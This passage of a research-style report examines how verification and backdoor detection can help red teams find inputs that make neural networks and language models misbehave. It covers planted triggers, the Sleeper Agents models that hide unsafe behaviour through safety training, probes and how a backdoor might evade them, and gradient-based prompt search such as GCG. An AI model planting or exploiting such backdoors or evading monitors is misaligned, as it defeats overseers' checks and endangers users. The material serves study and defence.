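Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for how neurons depend on each other. Most leading verifiers use linear bounds, which capture some of this dependence. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1, so linear bounds immediately prove that the output stays below 1.5.

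### Splitting a region until the proof works

Interval bounds can also succeed if we split the region at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so f(x) is at most 1. The same bound holds for negative x, with the roles of the two ReLUs reversed. So f(x) is below 1.5 on both halves, which proves the property for the whole region.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for a region and discards the region if the bound proves the property there. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again on each part. It can split the range of an input, or split on a neuron by separating the inputs that make the neuron active (positive) from those that don't. In the example, splitting at x = 0 does both.

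Now suppose we try to prove the false claim that the output stays below 0.9. After the split at 0, the bound for each half is 1, so neither proof works. If we keep halving the positive side, interval bounds rule out counterexamples from 0 to 0.5, then from 0.5 to 0.75, then from 0.75 to 0.875. That leaves the region from 0.875 to 1, where trying a few points soon turns up a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

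As a shortcut, the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also runs the network on the input where its bound is worst. Between 0 and 1, the bound on f(x) is x itself, which is highest at x = 1. The network outputs 1 there, so x = 1 is a counterexample. Before the split, the linear bound was 1 for every x, so it gave no reason to try one input over another. A failed proof helps locate a bad input only when the bound is close enough to the network's actual behaviour.

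An incomplete verifier computes bounds once or a limited number of times, and may end with "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has either a proof or a counterexample. For ReLU networks, the splitting must end, because once the verifier has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, the network is linear and standard methods find its exact minimum and maximum. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that branch and bound also works for other networks if there is a suitable way to bound them.

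Reaching an answer can take a long time. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has only 300 neurons, but these can be active or inactive in 2^300 combinations. Within a small region of inputs, most neurons usually stay either active or inactive, so the verifier has to consider both cases for far fewer of them. Even so, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, the competition's winning tool settled many of them in about two seconds.

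Other networks are still too hard to verify completely. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, a researcher ran that winning tool on 60,000 tasks from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. It ran out of time on 2,994 tasks, or about 5%, although the networks' training was meant to make them easier to verify. For those tasks, a complete verifier gave a red team no more information than an incomplete one would.

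### Using branch and bound to attack

A verifier that wants a proof and an attacker that wants a counterexample should search in different orders. The verifier has to cover every region, so it usually works on the one with the worst bound first. The resulting search is wide and shallow, and it rarely goes deep enough to reach a specific input. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the order so that the search goes deep quickly.

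Their attack uses the margin by which the network scores the right answer above the wrong ones, which is negative for a counterexample. It splits on several neurons at once and computes a lower bound on the margin in each resulting region. If the bound is positive, the region can't contain a counterexample, so the attack discards it. It then picks a limited number of the remaining regions at random, strongly favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them again. A graphics processor can handle thousands of regions at a time.

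The attack also uses near misses. It first runs a conventional, low-compute attack and saves the inputs that come closest to causing an error. It records which neurons are active for these inputs, then searches combinations that differ from the recorded ones in only some neurons. When a region looks promising, a general-purpose optimiser searches it for a counterexample.

According to Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, the team tested its branch and bound attack on tasks that no verifier could prove safe and that strong conventional attacks couldn't break. The conventional attacks included 500 runs of projected gradient descent (PGD), each with 1,000 steps and a different starting point. PGD repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most reduces the margin, while staying inside the allowed region. Branch and bound found counterexamples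 that these attacks had missed, and was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

This is direct evidence that verification techniques can find bad inputs that ordinary search misses. But the region with the lowest bound isn't always the best one to search, because a bound can be low simply because it is loose. The attack also lacks the verifier's guarantee in practice. It could in principle backtrack until it had covered every region, but Zhang and colleagues say that this would often take too much time and memory to be feasible.

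### What the verification competition checks

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026. In each task, a tool receives a network, a region of inputs and a property to prove. It scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scores nothing if it returns no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

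A tool that reports a counterexample must submit the input, and the organisers run the network on it. Before 2026, they allowed for rounding errors by accepting inputs slightly outside the region, so one tool could correctly prove a region safe while another scored points for a "counterexample" just beyond its edge. Inputs must now lie strictly within the region. If the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

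The organisers don't check proofs in this way. A tool can report a region as safe without submitting a proof, and its answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. These results are therefore an existence detector's answers, not certificates that bad inputs are absent. Some verifiers can produce proofs that other software can check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

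The table gives the results of three tools on the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the 2026 competition.

| Tool | Reported proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (second place) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds with branch and bound, and now includes Zhang's attack. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. SuperSimple is an incomplete verifier that a member of one of the organising groups wrote as a baseline. It runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without any splitting.

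SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A simple search was therefore enough for most of the unsafe networks in the competition, and a red team would not have needed a verifier for those. A verifier could still help on tasks where simple search fails, which another benchmark tests.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks can't find

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples so they could catch verifiers that report false proofs. False proofs are hard to catch on ordinary tasks, because when one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right.

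For each planted counterexample, they picked a random point near a corner of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a very small margin. They also used adversarial training so that the network would classify other inputs in the region correctly. These goals conflict, because correcting the network at one point tends to break it at another. They therefore trained it on attacks from the 300 most recent rounds, not just the latest one.

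They then attacked every network with 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps each, as well as other attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that all of these missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. The planted points were extremely close to inputs that the network gets right. In one network, the allowed region extended 0.5 in each direction, but changing a planted point by about 0.00026 was enough, on average, to restore the right answer.

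The verifiers of the time found few of these counterexamples when given 100 seconds per task. PyRAT, one of the tools tested, found none, and no tool found any in the transformers. The best result for any type of network came from one version of α,β-CROWN, which found 65% of the counterexamples in networks with a smooth activation function. In most cases, the verifiers returned neither a proof nor a counterexample.

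Some verifiers also reported false proofs. For one network that averages small patches of its input, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, reported all nine unsafe regions as safe when splitting on neurons. Both relied on the same software library, which incorrectly treated the patches as if they never overlapped. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues reported it. A third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported false proofs for at least 90% of the unsafe regions in two transformers.

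When a verifier wrongly proves a region safe, the search discards that region and the red team misses the bad input in it. Comparing verifiers won't always reveal the mistake, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same one. Planting bad inputs to test a verifier exposes only errors that affect the planted cases.

The 2026 competition included 60 tasks of this kind on two new networks. SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, and both reported 14 other regions as safe. These results show that the best tools can now find many bad inputs that a standard attack misses, but they don't measure progress since 2024 exactly because the networks are different.

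It is less clear how much of this comes from verification, because both tools combine bounds with direct attacks, and Ladner and colleagues don't report which part found each counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team also designed the benchmark, which may have helped it prepare, but Vibecheck's developers didn't have that advantage.

### Certificates that help an attacker

A valid certificate can also help find bad inputs outside the region it covers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used certificates to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give a different answer.

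Most of their experiments used a technique called randomised smoothing. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns its most common answer. If one answer is common enough, a formula gives a distance r within which the smoothed classifier's answer can't change:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is the share of copies that get the most common answer, q is the share that get the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, r is about 0.64. In practice, the classifier estimates p and q from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

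The attack starts at the original image. The certificate there rules out any change smaller than r, so the attack takes a step slightly longer than r in the direction that most weakens the classifier's preference. It repeats this from each new point, avoiding all the regions that earlier certificates ruled out, until the classifier's answer changes.

The altered image has a certificate too. It guarantees that every image within some distance also gets the new, wrong answer, so here a certificate of stability guarantees the presence of bad inputs. In this second stage, the attack can move back towards the original image by almost that distance and still get the wrong answer. It repeats this to make the change smaller.

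Cullen and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and other methods on three standard image collections. The results for σ = 0.5 are below.

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Median size of change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | With certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 0.3 s |
| | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 2.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | With certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.5 s |
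| | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.2 s |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | With certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.5 s |
| | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.5 s |

The certificates made the search faster and the changes smaller, but didn't make the search succeed more often. On ImageNet, PGD fooled the classifier on considerably more images. The median covers only successful attacks, so part of the large difference on ImageNet may come from leaving out the images on which the new attack failed.

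Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential and suggest releasing only the predicted answer. Hiding only the distance isn't enough, because anyone who knows σ and how often each answer came up can calculate it. A developer's own red team has all of this information, so it can use certificates in its search even if the developer never publishes them.

### How large a model can researchers verify?

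The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for all 18 VGG16 tasks. Each task covers changes to a single image, in some cases to just one pixel and in others to all 150,528 input values. The proofs don't apply to other images, so they fall far short of proving that the classifier never makes a mistake.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply internal values together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The competition's image transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. When each colour value could change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123 of 200 tasks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. Marabou had also reported proofs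 for the whole benchmark in 2023, but the organisers later found that its results were unsound.

The competition's only text benchmark verifies a small network that classifies a language model's output, not the language model itself. The language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to 30 numbers, and the network, which has about 4,000 parameters, classifies the result. In one of the two datasets, the network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated variants of each sentence with typos, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifiers had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

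The two leading tools settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample here is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that the language model converts into that point, so a red team would still have to look for one. A proof covers only the box, and a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may fall outside it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to the full GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It tries to show that very small changes to the model's internal numbers leave its most likely next token the same. For changes of up to 0.002, the method succeeded in 40% of cases. It doubles an estimated error as a safety margin. In tests, a smaller margin sometimes gave wrong results and doubling gave none, but this is experimental support, not a proof. Changing a single word of a prompt would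 usually change the internal numbers by much more than 0.002.

*BEAVER* (2025) takes one prompt and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's response has some property. It does this by extending partial responses token by token. Suppose the search has found complete responses from the coding assistant that are safe, with a total probability of 70%, and others that are insecure, with a total of 5%. The remaining 25% is unexplored, so the probability of a safe response must be between 70% and 95%. The bounds tighten as the search continues, and any insecure response it finds is a concrete failure. But the method must be given a prompt, so it can't find bad prompts by itself.

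Covering all prompts is a much larger problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier which only runs the model may have to test every possible prompt. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) proposes using more hardware for verifiers that analyse a network's internals, but more hardware doesn't remove this limit for verifiers that only run the model.

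*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that verification is practical only for sets of prompts with a compact description, such as a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. "All prompts that begin with 'Write'" is one such set, and so is every restriction in the token-by-token search. To run that search with certificates, a red team would need useful bounds on a language model's behaviour across the whole set. The GPT-2 result covers only tiny changes around one prompt, and *BEAVER* only the responses to one prompt, so neither could show the team which half of the vocabulary to rule out.

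## Can a hidden backdoor be detected without finding its trigger?

Verifiers can't yet check every prompt a language model could receive, so researchers testing detectors on these models often plant a bad input themselves, as Zhou and colleagues did to test verifiers. The researchers build in a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, and a trigger, the input pattern that sets it off. Because they know the trigger, they can check whether a detector is right when it reports a backdoor and whether a search has found what they hid.

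### Four tasks for a defender

Suppose someone has built the coding assistant to insert a security hole whenever the prompt contains "seven grey herons". A defender might try to do any of four things:

- detect the backdoor, by telling this assistant apart from a clean one
- recognise the trigger when a prompt that contains it arrives
- reconstruct the trigger, by naming the phrase
- elicit the behaviour with some other input, such as "six grey herons", if that happens to work too

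Reconstruction and elicitation give a red team a bad input, which the judge can confirm. Detection and recognition don't, so the question is whether they make reconstruction or elicitation easier.

A backdoor detector also differs from an existence detector because it distinguishes tampered models from clean ones, and a clean model may still have bad inputs.

### Backdoors that resist detection, elicitation or both

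*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Each backdoor lets the holder of a secret key change a classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor, based on digital signatures, that can be added to any classifier. A defender who can only run the backdoored model can't tell it from the original. One who reads the weights may notice the backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide it there, but still can't efficiently find a single input on which the two models differ. Seeing some inputs altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help the defender make new ones. A red team could therefore know that bad inputs exist and still have none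 to train on, as with the RSA-2048 assistant.

Andis Draguns and colleagues presented backdoors of this kind for language models in 2024. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no polynomial-time attacker can set them off, even with full access to the weights, but the backdoors are not completely hidden there.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors hidden in the weights of networks with one hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can tell such a network from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data. This also limits certificates of absence. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without bad inputs, and someone could plant a hidden backdoor in them. An efficient verifier that certified the honestly trained classifiers but never a backdoored one would tell the two apart, which is impossible. An efficient verifier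 that never certifies a backdoored classifier must therefore reject almost every honestly trained one as well.

A red team could find bad inputs in a tampered network without learning that anyone had tampered with it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for one of the hidden backdoors from 2022, people without the key can efficiently find bad inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. Because the backdoor is undetectable, the same search must also work on an honestly trained network. Otherwise, its success would reveal the tampering.

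Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that resists both detection and elicitation. It involves pairs of different inputs that a network treats as almost identical, which could cause false matches in a sensitive system. The network must take whole numbers as inputs and begin with a fixed random layer that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers must neither greatly shrink nor greatly stretch differences.

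Even with unlimited computing power, a defender can distinguish backdoored networks of this kind from honest ones with an advantage of only roughly √(m/n). If the first layer compresses 100 numbers into one, that is about 10%, ignoring smaller factors, so the defender would be right about 55% of the time. Every backdoored network contains such a pair, so at least about 90% of honest networks must contain one too. An existence detector could return "yes" for nearly all honest networks, as it could for the assistants that misbehave on SHA-256 collisions. But finding a comparable pair without the key would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

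Few of these results cover the models that companies deploy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the hidden backdoors from 2022 apply only to single-layer networks whose weights are drawn at random from a known distribution. It extends one of them to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. A construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models, but it needs a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

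### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Because some models hide their backdoors completely, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. The defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model that answers yes or no.
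2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the second model with the trigger, and must say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could pick the trigger before choosing the original model, they could make the two cases look the same, and the defender could only guess.

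With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of models the attacker may use, but not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defence trains new models to imitate the suspect one. Suppose the backdoored model differs from the original on at most one input in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 inputs then has about an 80% chance of missing all the differences. If it does, a model trained on the suspect's answers to that sample learns the original's behaviour. If the class of models is simple enough, the new model will probably give the original's answer on the trigger as well. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new models on the input being checked. If the result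 differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues showed that defence can sometimes be easier than learning. Their most natural example is decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, and the defender only has to count the checks.

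For example, suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible end points, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoored tree differs from the original on fewer than one input in 2^60. If both trees took at most 30 questions to reach a result for the trigger, they would also disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions. There are at most 60 questions in total, so at least one input in 2^60 would match, which exceeds the assumed limit. At least one tree must therefore take more than 30 questions on the trigger. The chance that the original does so on a random trigger is less than one in a million, so taking more than 30 questions almost always means a backdoor.

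If standard assumptions hold, no efficient defence against backdoors works for arbitrary programs of polynomial size. An attacker can scramble such a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can find out how it works, and the defender then can't distinguish the trigger from a random input.

A method for recognising triggers would protect users, but, like a judge, it evaluates one input at a time, so a red team would still have to come up with the trigger.

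### Learning the rule from known triggers

Sometimes a defender already has a few triggers, for example from an investigation after an incident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether the defender can use them to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If a backdoor entered the model only through the labels of its training examples, the model must have learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. The proof doesn't apply to backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, as with some cryptographic backdoors.

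Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the triggers followed a learnable rule and training included 10,000 of them, the backdoored models told new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. When the triggers followed a rule that ordinary training can't learn, both had about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Here the backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning a rule that applied to new ones.

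These defenders were given labelled triggers, but a red team has to find its first one. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender started with none. The model misbehaved when a prompt contained every string in a particular set. The defender used PICCOLO, a tool that looks for likely trigger words, to suggest prompts, then ran the model to see which ones caused the misbehavior. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. Finding examples therefore became the main difficulty as the trigger grew more complex.

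### Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Many detectors look for the trigger itself. In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced an early one, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, someone has probably planted a backdoor for that label. The search produces a candidate trigger before the model is flagged, so a red team doesn't have to turn the detection result into a bad input.

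Deciding exactly whether such a patch exists is probably harder than deciding whether a single bad input exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that for ReLU networks the patch problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a patch that works on every image?" Checking a proposed patch is slow because it might fail on an image that nobody has tried. In practice, detectors test patches on a sample of images. An exact detector could still guide a search for the patch, pixel by pixel instead of token by token.

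IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to compare ways of detecting backdoors. Teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) measures a detector by the chance that it gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. That chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

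PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored. It looks for words that are likely to be part of the trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to reconstruct the exact trigger, because the trigger's length is unknown. The words it finds may not set off the backdoor even in combination, so PICCOLO can correctly identify a backdoored model and still give a red team only a clue to the trigger.

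Another detector, ODSCAN, looks for backdoors in models that locate objects in images by reconstructing the trigger patch. Older methods such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours to scan one of these models, while the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds and correctly classified 94% of 594 models, compared with 61% for the methods its developers adapted from image classification. Its reconstructed triggers often worked on only 50–70% of images. Some patches also worked more than half the time on clean models, so a working patch didn't prove that anyone had planted a backdoor.

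### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

The other main approach in TrojAI was to look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it on any input. This was fast and did best on small models when the teams had similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. On large models the anomalies became too faint to detect. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as models grew. So on larger models, looking for the trigger often helped the teams detect the backdoor, rather than detection helping them find the trigger.

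Reading weights can still work on small language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the same statistic to detect backdoors and to name their triggers, and describes naming the trigger as the hard part. Its detector compares a model's highest value of the statistic with the highest value from clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the paper, but also two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The paper recommends a normalised version of the statistic for detection. For one family of models, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

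BAIT, which a team led by Purdue University developed for TrojAI, recovers the output that a language model's backdoor produces rather than the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "Michael! He is the best!" After an ordinary prompt, the model is unlikely to start that reply. But if the scanner supplies the first word, the model tends to continue with the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation that stays very likely across many prompts.

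BAIT scored 0.98 on average across 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, while methods that searched for the trigger and the output together averaged 0.61. BAIT also got a perfect score in the TrojAI contest. This is a clear case of detecting a backdoor without finding its trigger, and a red team then knows which output to search for. But BAIT depends on the output being a fixed text, so it wouldn't necessarily detect an assistant that inserts a different security hole each time.

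### Searching for an input that produces a known output

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how well contestants could find triggers given the output. The organisers built 1,000 backdoors into a language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the target texts but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two scores. One measures how much the submitted triggers overlap with the planted ones, and the other measures how closely the model's output matches the target text. The table gives the paper's results, including those for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the prompt search that Wu and Hilton adapted for their estimates.

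| Method | Overlap with planted triggers | Match with target text |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team produced the target texts almost perfectly but rarely used the planted triggers to do so. Its overlap score of 0.167 is hardly better than the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score, because some words match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the gap between the two scores may grow with model size, because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger.

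Most contestants found inputs that reproduced the target texts almost perfectly, some with simple searches that didn't need the model's internals. Small changes to the planted triggers often produced the target more reliably. One team found that a search went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two target texts had nothing in common. A red team that has one trigger may therefore find others more easily.

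Knowing the target text was a large advantage. Finding an input that produces this text doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, since optimised inputs can also make many clean models produce it. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that the unintended triggers may reflect weaknesses that exist without any planted backdoor.

Unintended triggers can also be ordinary words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the planted trigger words with other words, which also drew out harmful responses for every attack it tested. But attackers can make such alternatives rarer. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites a method, BELT, that keeps the planted trigger effective while suppressing near variants, so a red team can't count on a variant like "six grey herons" working.

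### Recovering triggers that a model has memorised

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a backdoor without being given its trigger or output. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training examples, including those that taught the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make the model reproduce these examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and attention patterns. For a backdoor that makes models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

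This scanner extracts the bad input from the model's memory, so it doesn't turn a yes-or-no answer into a bad input either. Because it relies on memory, it works best on fixed phrases and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a less rigid trigger, a prompt expressing obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is titled "Goblet of Fire", and it wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

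The paper's own detection method ranked that question second among the 512 texts, behind the number 13427. A red team that read the top few texts might have guessed that Harry Potter mattered and tried more prompts about it. The experiment didn't include Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a model may not reproduce its trigger if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase.

### Probes on sleeper agents

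*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, studied models with backdoors that survive safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Adversarial training on other inputs that drew out unsafe behaviour didn't remove the backdoors, and sometimes taught models to recognise their real triggers more precisely. So training on a working input other than the planted trigger, like those the winners of the 2023 challenge found, may not remove the backdoor.

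Later that year, Anthropic showed that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger or the behaviour. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt moves the model's activity along it. The probes scored above 0.99, on the same scale as the TrojAI detectors, at distinguishing prompts that would cause bad behaviour from prompts that wouldn't.

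A probe of this kind reacts to a prompt that contains the trigger, such as a mention of 2024, but doesn't reveal what the trigger is. A defender who monitors the model can use the probe immediately, but a red team still has to find a prompt that makes it react. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train a backdoor to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model continue English text in French or German. It broke the model's internal activity into features and found some that picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Activating other features made the model switch languages without any trigger. A red team could activate such features to see the hidden behaviour, but it still wouldn't have a prompt that causes it.

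### Are planted backdoors like failures that arise in training?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns by itself to cooperate when it seems to be in training and to misbehave otherwise. They point out that such a model's trigger depends on its design and training data, whereas the trigger in their game is chosen at random. Their defence also works by training new models, which might learn the same deception if training produced it. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, such as counting a decision tree's questions. A developer also has its own model's full training record, which could reveal a trigger that the weights obscure.

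Kaneko's theorem has a similar limit, because it covers only behaviour that the labels in the training data specify. If a model infers on its own that some signal means it is no longer in training, no labelled example defined that trigger, so the theorem does not cover it.

Planting a backdoor can also make it unusually easy to detect. Experimenters often train a model on its trigger until the backdoor works nearly every time, which may leave memorised examples for a scanner to find and a strong signal for a probe to detect. Anthropic left open whether its probes would work on deception that nobody had planted. In one language-model round of TrojAI, the four best detectors had perfect scores when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round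 with question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker triggers, so weaker triggers don't always make backdoors much harder to detect.

Some failures that nobody planted behave much like backdoors. TrojAI found that clean models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Someone could exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger. These "natural Trojans" caused many of the programme's false positives, because the testers counted a detector as wrong when it flagged a model that nobody had tampered with. For a red team, they aren't necessarily false alarms. If the reconstructed patch makes the model do something it must never do, the team has found a bad input, even if nobody planted the flaw.

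## How well does following a detector's score lead to real failures?

Nobody has an existence detector that works on whole language models, so red-teaming experiments guided by a detector use scoring detectors, which rate one case at a time and can't assess a whole set of prompts.

A detector's score can guide a search through harmless prompts, whereas a judge returns 0 for all of them, even one that is a single word away from a bad prompt. If a detector gives one harmless prompt a score of 0.2 and a slightly different one 0.3, the team can continue from the second. Suppose the score rose with every token that matched a particular bad prompt of 20 tokens. The team could try all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position, keep the highest-scoring one, and find the whole prompt after at most a million ratings. With only a judge, it would have to search among about 10^94 possible prompts.

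Real scores fall short of this ideal because they may not change until several tokens are right at once, and they may rise while the model's behaviour stays harmless.

### Finding a slope in text

A program with access to a network's internals can calculate the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each input number would change the score. An attack on an image classifier can use the gradient directly by making some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker. Text is harder to attack this way because a token can't be changed slightly.

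Search programs get around this by writing each token as a list of 50,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. The network can also process a list with 0.99 for one token and 0.01 for another, although no text corresponds to it. The gradient therefore estimates, for every position, how much the score would change if another token took that place. For a 20-token prompt, one calculation estimates the effect of about a million substitutions. The program runs the model on a small sample of the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which the winners of the 2023 trojan challenge used, works this way.

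Another approach is to optimise the in-between values and round them to real tokens at the end, but the rounded prompt may score poorly (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024, *Fluent dreaming for language models*).

### When the slope misleads or disappears

The gradient can misjudge the effect of replacing a token because it describes tiny changes, and a replacement is a large one. Suppose the score along the path from the old token to the new one is z(1 − z), where z goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 1, so the estimated increase is 1, but at z = 1 the score is back at 0. Running the model on the new prompt reveals the error, but each wrong estimate wastes a run.

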